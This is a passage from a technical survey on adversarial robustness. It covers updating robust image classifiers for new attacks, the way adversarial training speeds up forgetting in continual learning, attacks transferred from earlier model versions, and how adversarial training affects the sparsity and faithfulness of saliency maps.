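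Attackers can also benefit from blending. Tramèr and Boneh showed that combining ℓ∞ noise with a small rotation can be a stronger attack than using whichever of the two works better on each picture. Union accuracy therefore overestimates robustness if attackers can combine methods.

### Penalising changes in the logits

Dai and colleagues' second remedy works on the logits, the class scores before the model turns them into probabilities. They add a penalty to the training loss:

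$$\lambda\,\max_{x'\in C(x)}\big\|h(x')-h(x)\big\|_2$$

Here h(x) is the list of logits for the clean picture and C(x) is the set of pictures that the current attack can make from it. If an attack moves the logits from (5, 3, 1) to (4, 4, 1), the distance is √2, or about 1.41, and λ = 0.5 adds 0.71 to the loss. The penalty resembles the second term of TRADES but uses a distance between logits instead of the KL divergence between probabilities. To save time, Dai and colleagues search for the farthest logits with a single step.

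The penalty is based on a bound on how much attacks can raise the model's loss. The bound uses the farthest that each attack can move a picture's logits, averaged over the pictures. The model's loss under the worse of two attacks exceeds its clean loss by at most a constant times the sum of the two averages, plus an allowance for sampling error. Shorter distances therefore lower the limit on how much either attack can raise the loss. A similar bound limits the difference between the losses under the two attacks.

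This bound applies to one model at one moment, so it doesn't prove that the model will stay robust to an old attack during fine-tuning. If an update uses only StAdv, the penalty doesn't directly limit how far an ℓ2 attack can move the logits.

The largest benefit came before any update. Setting λ = 1 in the initial ℓ2 training raised StAdv accuracy from 2.08% to 48.23%, although the model had never trained on StAdv. It also raised union accuracy over all four attacks from 1.24% to 31.27% and lowered clean accuracy by less than 2 points. Three updates with sampled replay and the penalty then raised union accuracy only to 34.92%.

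That jump in StAdv accuracy needs checking with a black-box attack, because Dai and colleagues measured it with one 20-step gradient attack. Tramèr and Boneh found that training on several gradient attacks can cause gradient masking on MNIST, where a model that appeared robust had only 52% accuracy under attacks that didn't use gradients. StAdv accuracy also depends heavily on λ, and was 17.44% in a similar experiment with λ = 0.5.

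### Updating compared with training from scratch

The next table compares the CIFAR-10 models after training on all four attacks. The first five rows are sequences that start with ℓ2, and their total hours include the initial training.

| Procedure | Clean | Union | Hours for last update | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 90.41% | 2.49% | 3.11 | 16.14 |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 90.45% | 19.20% | 4.24 | 27.91 |
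| Sampled replay | 86.64% | 29.44% | 2.34 | 15.69 |
| Sampled replay, with penalty | 87.62% | 34.92% | 3.35 | 26.86 |
| Worst attack for each picture | 83.64% | 36.02% | 8.45 | 26.75 |
| From scratch, random attacks | 86.32% | 30.76% | | 13.15 |
| From scratch, average over attacks | 87.77% | 30.39% | | 51.55 |
| From scratch, worst attack for each picture | 84.30% | 37.44% | | 61.09 |

The penalty helps but can't replace replay. Among the sequences, choosing the worst attack gives the highest union accuracy and takes about as long in total as sampled replay with the penalty. Compared with sampled replay, its union accuracy is 1.10 points higher but its clean accuracy is 3.98 points lower, so by the break-even formula it makes fewer mistakes only if attackers alter more than about 78% of the inputs.

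The hours are approximate. Another table in the paper gives 11.15 hours instead of 17.17 for the initial training with the penalty, which would reduce that sequence's total to 20.84. The times for training from scratch include only the epochs up to each model's best version, and a developer would have to train longer to identify that version.

If all four attacks are known at the start, training from scratch on randomly chosen attacks takes about half as long as the penalised sequence, though its union accuracy is 4 points lower. Repeated fine-tuning saves time when the attacks appear one by one. Dai and colleagues estimate that retraining after every new attack would take 44 hours in total, compared with about 17 for fine-tuning without the penalty.

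Training from scratch gives better results on other datasets. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The sequences that start with ℓ∞ continue with StAdv, ReColor and ℓ2. All figures are union accuracies after four attacks, and the last column again uses the worst attack for each picture.

| Dataset and first attack | Sampled replay | Sampled replay, with penalty | Worst-attack fine-tuning | From scratch |
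|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 29.44% | 34.92% | 36.02% | 37.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 37.23% | 38.24% | 41.48% | 37.44% |
| ImageNette, ℓ2 | 36.31% | 42.62% | 41.40% | 55.31% |
| ImageNette, ℓ∞ | 50.55% | 51.95% | 54.19% | 55.31% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 10.57% | 8.11% | 14.55% | 18.74% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 15.83% | 15.96% | 18.61% | 19.15% |

Training from scratch won every comparison on ImageNette and CIFAR-100. On ImageNette, it beat the best sequence by nearly 13 points when the first attack was ℓ2 and by about 1 point when it was ℓ∞. Starting with ℓ∞ therefore looks better, although the order of the later attacks also differed. The penalty is less dependable than replay and made one CIFAR-100 sequence worse.

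### When to update and when to retrain

A quick update is nearly always worth making before deciding whether to retrain, because the deployed model may have almost no defence against the new attack. The original ℓ2 model classified only 2% of images correctly under StAdv. Sampled replay with the penalty took about three and a half hours per update on CIFAR-10, so the developer can deploy the updated model in the meantime.

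On CIFAR-10, the model trained from scratch on the worst attacks has 2.52 points higher union accuracy than the penalised ℓ2 sequence but 3.32 points lower clean accuracy. By the break-even formula, retraining from scratch would therefore lead to fewer mistakes than the sequence only if attackers alter more than about 57% of the inputs. On ImageNette, union accuracy is 12.69 points higher and clean accuracy 2.04 points lower, so the threshold is about 14%.

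A developer won't have these figures before retraining, but can train a small reference model on the new attack alone. In the ImageNette sequence that began with ℓ2, the final model had 43.13% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, while a model trained only on ℓ∞ had 56.94%. This gap could mean that the attacks conflict or that fine-tuning hasn't trained the model properly on the new one. Here the model trained from scratch on all four attacks also reached 56.94%, so conflict can't explain the gap. The reference model took 1.7 hours to train, and full retraining took 14.6 hours.

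If the gap is small, further updates are probably enough. If it is large, a longer update is worth trying before retraining, since training for 25 epochs instead of 10 raised the penalised CIFAR-10 sequence from 34.92% to 36.83%. Every update should end with tests on all known attacks, including those left out of replay.

### Why old attacks are easier to keep than old data

A developer who still has an attack's code and the original training images can generate new adversarial examples against the model's current weights whenever an update needs them, and doesn't need to store the old ones. Deleted training data can't be regenerated this way, so methods for learning new tasks often store a sample of the old data, as *Adversarial Robust Memory Based Continual Learner* (2025) does.

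Replay is harder if the developer has only a few examples of an attack and not the program that made them. *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case by storing a statistical summary of the features from past attacks and generating artificial features from it.

Wang, Wang and Qian also store summaries, but give each attack its own router, a small layer that decides which add-on modules process the picture. A separate network chooses the router. On ImageNet, their model had 61% to 64% accuracy under each of seven attacks, compared with 55% to 58% for the best earlier method they tested. An attacker who knows about the routers could try to make this network choose the wrong one, so the whole system needs testing with an adaptive attack.

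## Adding new tasks or classes to a robust model

A robust model may later have to recognise classes that weren't in its training data. By then the developer may have deleted most of the old training pictures to save space or to comply with privacy rules. Continual learning means learning a sequence of tasks in this way.

A common safeguard against forgetting is to replay a small memory of old examples during later training. In the simplest form, called experience replay, the memory is a random sample. In the most detailed experiments on images, adversarial training sped up forgetting even with replay. A 2026 method for language models uses adversarial perturbations to reduce forgetting, but these perturbations are much milder.

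### Measuring forgetting

Khan, Zaidi and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that attacks could easily fool ordinary continual learners in each of three settings. In task-incremental learning, the model knows which task each input belongs to. If the task was to tell cats from dogs, the model only has to choose between those two labels. In class-incremental learning, it has to choose among all the classes it has learned, which is much harder. In domain-incremental learning, the labels stay the same but the kind of input changes.

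The usual measure of forgetting compares a model's best accuracy on each old task with its accuracy at the end:

$$F=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{l<T}a_{l,j}-a_{T,j}\Big)$$

Here T is the number of tasks and a_{l,j} is the accuracy on task j after training on task l. If accuracy on a task peaks at 95% and ends at 30%, forgetting on that task is 65 percentage points. The average excludes the last task because no further training follows it.

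F has to be read together with the final accuracy, because a low F can mean that the model learned little in the first place. A model that never got above 40% accuracy on a task can't lose more than 40 points on it.

### The effect of adversarial training on CIFAR-10

Mi, Tang and colleagues studied this in *Adversarial Robust Memory Based Continual Learner*, first published in 2023. They divided CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and trained a ResNet-18 on one task after another. The table compares ordinary training with PGD training at ε = 8/255, and each arrow points from the ordinary result to the adversarial one. Runs with stored pictures use experience replay. Robust accuracy is accuracy under 20-step PGD.

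| Choice at test time | Stored pictures | Final clean accuracy | Forgetting, clean | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes | None | 19.66% → 19.34% | 96.39 → 91.93 | 5.17% → 15.65% |
| All classes | 200 | 48.80% → 28.18% | 60.00 → 80.58 | 0.27% → 17.86% |
| All classes | 5,120 | 83.34% → 61.88% | 15.35 → 37.72 | 0.08% → 27.28% |
| All classes | All data, trained together | 91.81% → 79.33% | | 0.00% → 50.93% |
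| Known task | None | 66.84% → 65.33% | 37.42 → 34.43 | 4.44% → 27.71% |
| Known task | 200 | 92.89% → 84.49% | 5.00 → 10.23 | 0.01% → 44.30% |
| Known task | 5,120 | 96.84% → 91.24% | 0.71 → 2.56 | 0.06% → 56.59% |
| Known task | All data, trained together | 98.17% → 94.80% | | 0.00% → 74.63% |

When the network learns all ten classes together, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 12.5 points. When it learns them in sequence with replay, the loss is about 21 points whether the memory holds 200 or 5,120 pictures, and the gain in robust accuracy is much smaller. By the break-even formula, adversarial training leads to fewer mistakes on ten classes learned together if attackers alter more than about 20% of the inputs. For classes learned in sequence, the threshold is 54% with 200 stored pictures and 44% with 5,120. If the model is given each input's task, the thresholds fall to 4%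 for classes learned together, 16% with 200 stored pictures and 9% with 5,120.

Besides experience replay, Mi and colleagues tested three more elaborate replay methods with both memory sizes. In the class-incremental setting, adversarial training increased forgetting by 13 to 35 points across all four methods and both memory sizes.

Forgetting didn't increase in the rows without stored pictures, but this is weak evidence that adversarial training can be harmless. A final accuracy of about 20% on ten classes means that the network gets the last two classes nearly all right and the other eight nearly all wrong. Since it has forgotten the old tasks almost completely, F roughly equals the peak accuracy on those tasks, which adversarial training lowers. With a known task, the difference of 3 points is smaller than the variation of about 7 points between runs.

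### Why attacked new pictures speed up forgetting

Mi and colleagues trace the faster forgetting to the loss function. With cross-entropy, training raises the correct class's score and lowers each wrong class's score in proportion to the probability the model gives that class.

Suppose a network has learned aeroplanes and cars and is now learning birds and cats. The table shows invented probabilities for a picture of a bird. The last column is for a remedy described below.

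| Class | Clean picture | Attacked picture | Attacked, with calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird (new, correct) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Cat (new) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Aeroplane (old) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.016 |
| Car (old) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.004 |

The attack raises the loss on a bird image by moving probability from the new class, "bird", to the other classes. Early in a new task, it can easily move probability to old classes such as "aeroplane" because the network has already been trained well on them. When the attack raises the aeroplane probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the training update pushes the aeroplane score down four times as hard. The update changes weights that the network also uses for real aeroplanes, so the aeroplane scores on those images are likely to fall too.

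Attacking a stored picture has the opposite effect. The attack raises the network's "bird" score for an aeroplane, so training lowers that score and raises the "aeroplane" score more than it would for a clean picture. Mi and colleagues report that attacking only the stored pictures reduced forgetting of clean images, though they give no figures. When they attacked both stored and new pictures, the new ones had the stronger effect. One likely reason is that the network can memorise a small set of stored pictures. If half of each batch is stored pictures, each of 200 stored pictures appears 50 times as often as each of 10,000 new ones. Once the network fits the stored pictures, they do little to counter the effect of the new ones.

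A small memory also weakens the training attack. The network overfits to the few old pictures it has, so its input gradients point in different directions from those of a network trained on all the data. The difference was smaller with 5,120 stored pictures. The weaker attack probably explains part of the gap between 17.86% and 50.93% robust accuracy.

### Remedies for image classifiers

The first remedy Mi and colleagues propose is logit calibration, which subtracts a number from each class score during training. The number is larger for classes with fewer training pictures. If the example has 100 stored pictures of each old class and 5,000 of each new one, calibration multiplies the odds of an old class against a new one by 100/5,000, or 0.02. The aeroplane probability then falls from 0.4 to 0.016, and almost all the downward push disappears. An extra constant can strengthen the effect.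 The finished model uses its scores without calibration.

They also choose more carefully which pictures to store. For each picture, they count how many of the ten attack steps fool the network, then store a random selection of the pictures for which fewer than five steps do. These pictures lie further from the decision boundary, so the network should retain them more easily.

*Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) takes nearly the opposite approach and concentrates on pictures near the decision boundary. Its method, TABA, blends a stored picture and a new one in roughly equal parts, choosing pictures that the network misclassified under attack in the previous epoch, and trains on an attacked version of the blend. TABA builds on iCaRL, which stores the pictures closest to each class's average and trains the new model to match the old one's outputs.

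The next table gives the gains in the class-incremental setting. Robust accuracy here is accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Change | Dataset and memory | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Forgetting, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More stored pictures, PGD training | CIFAR-10, 200 → 5,120 | 28.18% → 61.88% | 16.94% → 26.69% | 80.58 → 37.72 |
| Calibration and selection, PGD training | CIFAR-10, 200 | 28.18% → 35.68% | 16.94% → 18.16% | 80.58 → 71.18 |
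| Calibration and selection, TRADES | CIFAR-10, 200 | 22.42% → 43.34% | 15.53% → 18.35% | 77.25 → 33.40 |
| Calibration and selection, TRADES | CIFAR-100, 500 | 7.59% → 23.24% | 5.11% → 7.50% | 68.13 → 24.29 |
| TABA | CIFAR-10, 2,000 | 60.36% → 65.97% | 16.71% → 19.74% | |
| TABA | CIFAR-100, 2,000 | 46.67% → 45.16% | 9.99% → 11.21% | |

With PGD training, a larger memory helps far more than calibration does. Storing 5,120 CIFAR images takes only about 16 MB, so a developer who is allowed to keep old data should try a larger memory first. But the larger memory didn't help TRADES without calibration, and clean accuracy fell slightly to 20.36%.

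Calibration helps clean accuracy much more than robust accuracy, and it may work mainly by correcting the imbalance between old and new classes. With TRADES and no extra constant, calibration raised clean accuracy from 22.42% to 38.85%. Adding the constant cut forgetting from 47.53 to 21.76 points, partly because the network learned the new classes less well, but clean accuracy fell to 37.88%.

Some developers can't keep any pictures from earlier tasks. *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (2025) describes a method that stores only the average features of each old class. While the model learns a new task, an attack alters the new pictures until their features resemble one of these averages, and the altered pictures are used in place of the missing ones. The method is meant to reduce forgetting, not to resist attacks, so a developer would still have to test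 whether it preserves robustness.

### Attacks built on earlier versions

Updating a model in stages lets attackers who have an earlier version build adversarial examples on it and use them against the current one. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning*, tested this on CIFAR-100, adding ten classes at each of ten stages. They used a ResNet-type network and four replay methods, all without adversarial training at first. They measured how often an attack changed a prediction the final model had got right.

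PGD examples built on the first-stage model succeeded 70% to 84% of the time, depending on the replay method, while attacks built directly on the final model succeeded 78% to 94% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because the first-stage attacks used only images from the first ten classes and the direct attacks used images from all hundred. On MNIST, even direct PGD attacks succeeded less than 15% of the time for three of the four methods, so we can learn little from those results about whether attacks transfer.

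AutoAttack transferred less well, with success rates of 11% to 65% from the first stage. It stops as soon as it fools the target model, so its images may lie just across that model's decision boundary. The attack that works best on one version of a model therefore doesn't always transfer best to the next.

Kim and Lee give two reasons why the attacks transfer. Successive versions have similar weights and features, so the same perturbations tend to work on both. Later versions also have steeper losses, since they have to fit more classes into the same space. On MNIST, attacks transferred better from the fourth stage to the fifth than from the fifth to the fourth, which similarity alone would not explain.

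They then tried TABA and two versions of FLAIR, another adversarial training method for continual learning. All three lowered the attacks' success rates, but FGSM examples generated from the ninth-stage model still fooled the final model nearly half the time, so publishing a model's old weights can be unsafe even after the model has been replaced.

### New training as an attack on old knowledge

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* that ordinary training on a new task acts like an attack on the old one, but one that changes the network's weights rather than its inputs.

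For example, suppose a network has only two weights, and moving the first by a and the second by b raises the old task's loss by 50a² + 0.005b². Moving only the second weight by 0.1 adds 0.00005 to the loss, while moving only the first by 0.1 adds 0.5, which is 10,000 times as much. Deep networks have very few directions in which the loss rises this steeply, so a random update would mostly move the weights in other directions.

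Peng and colleagues found that learning a new task disproportionately changes a network along the directions in which the old task's loss rises most steeply. They trained a ResNet-18, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer (a network without convolutions or attention) on one part of CIFAR-100 and then another. Nearly 10% of the new task's update lay along the steepest 0.06% of directions for the old task. This made forgetting about a thousand times worse than a random update of the same size would. The effect persisted when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of text.

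Their explanation is that training leaves each layer's weights with only a few strong directions. Signals and gradients for both tasks have to pass through those layers, so the layers channel the new task's updates into the directions that matter to the old task. The proof covers only the first training step in deep networks without nonlinear units.

Gradient projection methods reduce forgetting by removing the parts of an update that would change a layer's response to old inputs. Peng and colleagues added backGP, which also removes the parts that affect outputs to which the old task's loss is sensitive. With CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, adding backGP to one such method raised final accuracy from 81.96% to 86.61%. Tasks lost an average of 1.43 points of accuracy after being learned, compared with 8.44 without backGP, although accuracy immediately after learning was 1.66 points lower. The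 experiments used ordinary training and measured clean accuracy, so they didn't test whether backGP preserves robustness.

The theory is compatible with the faster forgetting that Mi and colleagues measured. Attacked pictures produced larger gradients in the final layer, and forgetting grows roughly with the square of the update's length. An update 1.5 times as long in the same direction would therefore cause about 2.25 times as much forgetting.

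### Using perturbations to reduce forgetting

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, report less forgetting with adversarial perturbations than without them. They used LoRA to train Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, on six text tasks one after another, with 2,000 training examples per task. The tasks included detecting anger in tweets, sorting news by topic and writing headlines.

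Their method, AdvCL, perturbs the embeddings that represent pieces of text inside the model. It has three parts:

- For a quarter of each batch, it takes one attack step that raises the loss and trains on the result.
- For another eighth, it moves the model's representation of the text towards the average for the previous task and trains the model to give the correct answer anyway.
- A penalty discourages representations that lie too close to the average for the current task.

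AdvCL lowered forgetting from 3.42 to 1.50 points and raised average performance from 55.21 to 56.64. Performance is accuracy or, for writing tasks, overlap with a reference text. Averaged over five attacks, forgetting fell from 8.78 to 2.76 and performance rose from 37.47 to 44.22. But four of the five attacks perturb embeddings directly, which an attacker who can only send text to the model can't do. Liu and colleagues estimate that the method adds 37.5% to training compute.

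The benefit depends heavily on the strength of the attack, as the results for the first part alone show.

| Attack on the embeddings | Budget (ℓ2) | Average performance | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 55.21 | 3.42 |
| Random noise | 0.10 | 55.14 | 3.38 |
| One step | 0.10 | 55.90 | 2.70 |
| Three steps | 0.10 | 55.81 | 3.56 |
| Ten steps | 0.10 | 55.94 | 3.93 |
| One step | 0.15 | 53.87 | 6.04 |
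| One step | 0.20 | 54.78 | 4.90 |
| One step | 0.30 | 56.66 | 1.55 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that budgets of 0.15 and 0.20 are large enough to interfere with clean learning but too small to smooth the model consistently. Chance could also explain part of the pattern, because each task has only 200 test examples. A 2-point difference in forgetting over five old tasks amounts to about 20 examples.

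These results don't contradict the ones on CIFAR-10, because the training methods differ. Mi and colleagues replaced every training picture with the result of a ten-step attack and trained all the weights of a small network. AdvCL keeps most of each batch clean, gives the attacked examples a weight of 0.1 in the loss, and leaves the pretrained weights fixed. The classification tasks also reuse the answers 0, 1, 2 and so on, with an instruction explaining what they mean, so there are no separate outputs for old classes that training could lower. The mechanism in the bird example therefore mostly doesn't apply. When Liu and colleagues used more attack steps, forgetting rose above the level without perturbations, as expected from the image experiments.

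Replay remains a strong alternative for language models. Storing and replaying 2% of each task's examples, or 40 per task, lowered forgetting to 1.70 points. Adding the one-step attack lowered forgetting further to 1.30 points and gave an average performance of 57.89, both better than AdvCL without replay.

### Checking an update

The following procedure for adding classes to a robust image model combines lessons from these experiments, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

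1. **Keep old test pictures.** A fixed set for every old class is essential, even if most of the training data has to go. Before the update, record the model's clean and robust accuracy on each class.
2. **Train a comparison model.** Apply the same update with the same memory but without adversarial training. If it forgets much less, the attacks on new pictures are probably speeding up forgetting, and calibration or a larger memory may help. Milder attacks on the new pictures are also worth trying.
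3. **Measure every task after every update.** Record accuracy immediately after learning as well as at the end. If forgetting is low but accuracy on the new classes is poor, the model is protecting old knowledge by failing to learn.
4. **Use AutoAttack on the scores that the deployed model uses.** On CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues measured 36.83% robust accuracy for plain adversarial training under seven-step PGD, but 16.71% under AutoAttack. Storing some boundary pictures gave almost the same PGD result, 36.91%, but only 10.88% under AutoAttack. The attack shouldn't include the training calibration. When Mi and colleagues added it, AutoAttack became much weaker, and one model's robust accuracy appeared to rise from 18.35% to 41.76%. If the model knows the task, the attack should aim only at labels from that task.
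5. **Attack the new model with examples from old versions.** Run PGD on every version that an attacker could have, using the full budget. Use the same pictures for direct attacks, so that the success rates are comparable.
6. **Compare the result with full retraining.** On CIFAR-10, training on all classes together gave much higher clean and robust accuracy than replay with 5,120 pictures. With five tasks of equal size, retraining on everything after each task takes 15 task-sized training runs, while replay takes 9 if half of every later batch is stored pictures. With 20 tasks, the totals are 210 and 39. A developer who still has the old data and adds classes only occasionally should therefore usually retrain.

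## Explaining a robust image model by its input gradients

A developer may have to explain a model's decisions, for example to a doctor who wants to know why the model classed a mole as cancerous. Saliency maps are a common way to do this. Robust models produce much clearer-looking maps than standard models, but it is less certain that these maps explain the decisions better.

### How a saliency map is made

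The simplest saliency map plots the input gradient of one class score, usually that of the predicted class. Calculating the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. A colour picture has three values per pixel, so the three derivatives have to be combined. If they are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, adding their absolute values gives the pixel a saliency of 0.8. In a study of skin lesions, *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) also capped the top 1% of values so that a few extreme pixels didn't make the rest look black.

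A standard model's gradient map usually looks like static spread over the object and the background. Ordinary training lets the network add up thousands of weak features from all over the picture, and nothing in its loss keeps the derivatives at neighboring pixels similar. Adversarial training penalizes all these derivatives, because the attack exploits all of them at once. The training loss is therefore lowest when large derivatives remain only where they help predict the label enough to outweigh the penalty, which in photographs is mostly on the object and along its outline.

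A derivative describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose a score is twice the brightness of one pixel, up to a maximum of 1, and the pixel's brightness is 0.8. The score is at its maximum, so the derivative is zero and the map shows nothing, even though blacking out the pixel would reduce the score to zero. Integrated gradients, a common alternative, averages the derivative along a path from a black picture to the real one and multiplies that average by the pixel's brightness. Here the average is 1.25, so the method attributes 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, the full score, to the pixel.

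### Three meanings of "interpretable"

A saliency map can be called interpretable because it is sparse, aligned or faithful. A sparse map concentrates most of the saliency in a few pixels, an aligned map highlights what a person would consider important, and a faithful map highlights what the model uses.

A map can have one of these properties without the other. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them, a faithful map highlights the snow and looks wrong to a person. A map that only traces the outlines in a picture looks sensible whatever the model does. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) give deconvolution and guided backpropagation as real examples in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*. Both methods produce sharp maps, but earlier work had shown that they partly reconstruct the picture instead of explaining the decision.

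Researchers can calculate sparsity from the map alone, but measuring alignment requires a person to judge the map or a reference picture to compare it with. Only faithfulness requires experiments on the model, which may be why there is the least evidence for it.

### Why ℓ∞ training makes gradients sparser

For a small enough budget, the loss near a picture is roughly a straight-line function of the change δ. The worst change then shifts every value by ε in the harmful direction, as in the linear classifier described earlier, and the loss becomes

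$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\;\approx\;L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_xL(x)\|_1$$

The last term is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the input gradient. Adversarial training therefore acts approximately like ordinary training with a penalty on that sum.

This penalty favours gradients with a few large entries. For example, suppose two gradients for a CIFAR-10 picture both have a Euclidean length of 1. If the first has only one nonzero entry, its sum of absolute values is 1. If all 3,072 entries of the second are equal, each is about 0.018 and the sum is about 55. At ε = 8/255, the penalty is 0.03 for the first gradient and 1.74 for the second. For an ℓ2 attack, the penalty is ε times the Euclidean length, so it would be the same for both.

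*Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) derives this result and shows that its error is at most λ/2 times the squared Euclidean length of δ, where λ measures how quickly the gradient can change. A perturbation that changes every pixel value by ε is eight times as long at the usual budget of ε = 8/255 as at 1/255, so the bound is 64 times looser. The argument is therefore more convincing for small budgets. It also concerns the gradient of the loss, while many maps plot the gradient of a class score, which can have a different pattern.

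### A theorem for two-layer networks

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proved a more exact version for two-label classifiers with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones. The training objective is the sum of the ordinary loss, the average amount by which an attack can push the score in the wrong direction, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

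The theorem describes what happens as the training set and the hidden layer grow without limit. The budget ε and the strength of the weight decay, λ, both shrink to zero, but slowly, and their ratio λ/ε settles at a positive number α. With n training examples and n hidden units, for instance, both could equal n^(−1/3). The trained networks then have a subsequence that converges to a function f with the lowest possible average loss. Among all functions that achieve this loss, f has the smallest value of

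$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_1+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

The first term is the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient, which favours sparse maps. The second term is the Barron seminorm, the smallest weight-decay penalty that a network of unlimited width could have while representing f.

The proof assumes that training reaches the minimum or comes very close to it, and that some function with a finite Barron seminorm achieves the lowest loss. It also assumes that the inputs have positive density everywhere in a bounded region, whereas real photographs occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible pictures. The objective resembles TRADES and matches the usual adversarial training only for certain special losses.

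The result also applies less to cross-entropy, the usual loss, than it seems to. Under these assumptions, only the function whose scores give the true probability of each label minimises the average cross-entropy. Because there is only one minimiser, the gradient term cannot select a sparser one, so any extra sparsity has to come from training with limited data and a budget above zero.

Lunk and colleagues also measured sparsity, using a formula that ignores the overall size of the gradient:

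$$\text{Hoyer sparsity}=\frac{\sqrt d-\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt d-1}$$

Here g is the gradient and d is its number of entries. The result is 0 if all entries have the same size and 1 if only one is nonzero. For two-layer networks trained to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10, the result was about 0.12 with ordinary training, 0.20 with adversarial training and 0.22 with the objective in the theorem. The increase is modest. A gradient of 3,072 random Gaussian numbers would score about 0.21, so a map can become sparser by this measure and still be far from highlighting just a few pixels.

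Their deep networks fit the theory better than its assumptions would suggest. The Hoyer sparsity of the input gradients rose with the ℓ∞ budget in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Training against ℓ2 attacks didn't raise it, and weight decay alone didn't raise it much, so the choice of norm seems to matter. The gradients were not strictly sparse, because most entries were very close to zero but few were exactly zero.

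*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) used the Gini index, which is also higher when fewer pixels hold most of the saliency. Adversarial training raised the index from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.54 to 0.74 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on ImageNette.

### Why the map resembles the picture

Sparsity doesn't explain why the bright pixels should fall on the object. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain it through alignment, which they define as

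$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|x\cdot\nabla\Psi(x)|}{\|\nabla\Psi(x)\|_2}$$

where Ψ is the class score. (This α is unrelated to the one in the theorem.) For a given picture, alignment is largest when the gradient is proportional to the picture itself.

A linear classifier with score w·x has the same gradient, w, everywhere. Its alignment is |w·x|/‖w‖₂, which is also the Euclidean distance from the picture to the decision boundary. The boundary can only move further from a picture if the weights become more nearly proportional to that picture. For a two-pixel picture (3, 4), weights of (4, −2) give a distance of only 0.9, and weights of (1, 0) give 3. The largest possible distance is 5, which requires weights in the proportion 3 to 4.

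Adding a constant to the score breaks this link between robustness and alignment. With weights of (1, 0) and a constant of 10, the distance rises from 3 to 13, but the alignment stays at 3. In a ReLU network, the score is x·∇Ψ(x) plus a contribution from the constants in all its layers, so robustness can grow without better alignment.

Nonlinearity weakens the link further, because the gradient at the picture may not point towards the nearest boundary and may change on the way there. The distance to the boundary also depends on the difference between two class scores, while a saliency map normally shows the gradient of only one. Etmann and colleagues proved that the estimated distance is at most the alignment plus error terms for the constants and for this mismatch. This bound guarantees good alignment in a robust network only when the error terms are small.

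In their experiments, median alignment rose with median robustness on ImageNet. On MNIST it rose and then levelled off. They made their networks robust by penalizing the squared length of the loss gradient, so these results support a link between alignment and robustness in general, not one specific to adversarial training.

Alignment in this sense is also an imperfect proxy for what people see. MNIST's background pixels are zero, so they add nothing to x·∇Ψ(x), even if the absence of ink there affects the model's output. Adding a constant to every pixel value also changes the alignment, even if the model is adjusted for the shift and makes the same decisions.

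### Do clearer maps show what the model uses?

Kim and colleagues tested this by removing pixels and retraining. In ROAR (remove and retrain), they replaced the pixels that a map ranked highest with a constant value, trained a new network on the altered pictures and measured how far its accuracy fell. A good map should cause a large fall. KAR (keep and retrain) replaces the lowest-ranked pixels instead, so a good map should cause a small fall. For both scores, they subtracted the result for randomly chosen pixels. Retraining matters because a network trained only on unaltered pictures might fail on altered ones simply because they are unfamiliar.

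For a small CIFAR-10 network, both scores generally rose with the adversarial training budget, and accuracy on ordinary test pictures fell almost steadily as they rose. The exception to both trends was KAR for plain gradients after ℓ2 training. ℓ2 training was better for picking out important pixels without losing accuracy, and ℓ∞ training was better for picking out unimportant ones.

Kim and colleagues concluded that adversarial training makes gradients reflect the network's internal representation more accurately. The tests measure a new network's accuracy, so they support a narrower claim, that the highlighted pixels contain useful information about the label. The original model may have relied on other pixels. A map that covered the object could score well even for a classifier that used only the background.

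Gong and colleagues used a related test, DiffROAR, which compares the effects of removing the highest- and lowest-ranked pixels. They trained an EfficientNet on ImageNette with FGSM. Their ε applies to normalised pixel values, so it can't be compared directly with budgets such as 8/255.

| Training ε | Gini index | DiffROAR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.53% | 1.81% | 89.04% |
| 0.01 | 56.73% | 2.95% | 90.46% |
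| 0.05 | 62.04% | 2.12% | 84.13% |
| 0.10 | 65.53% | 1.97% | 78.85% |

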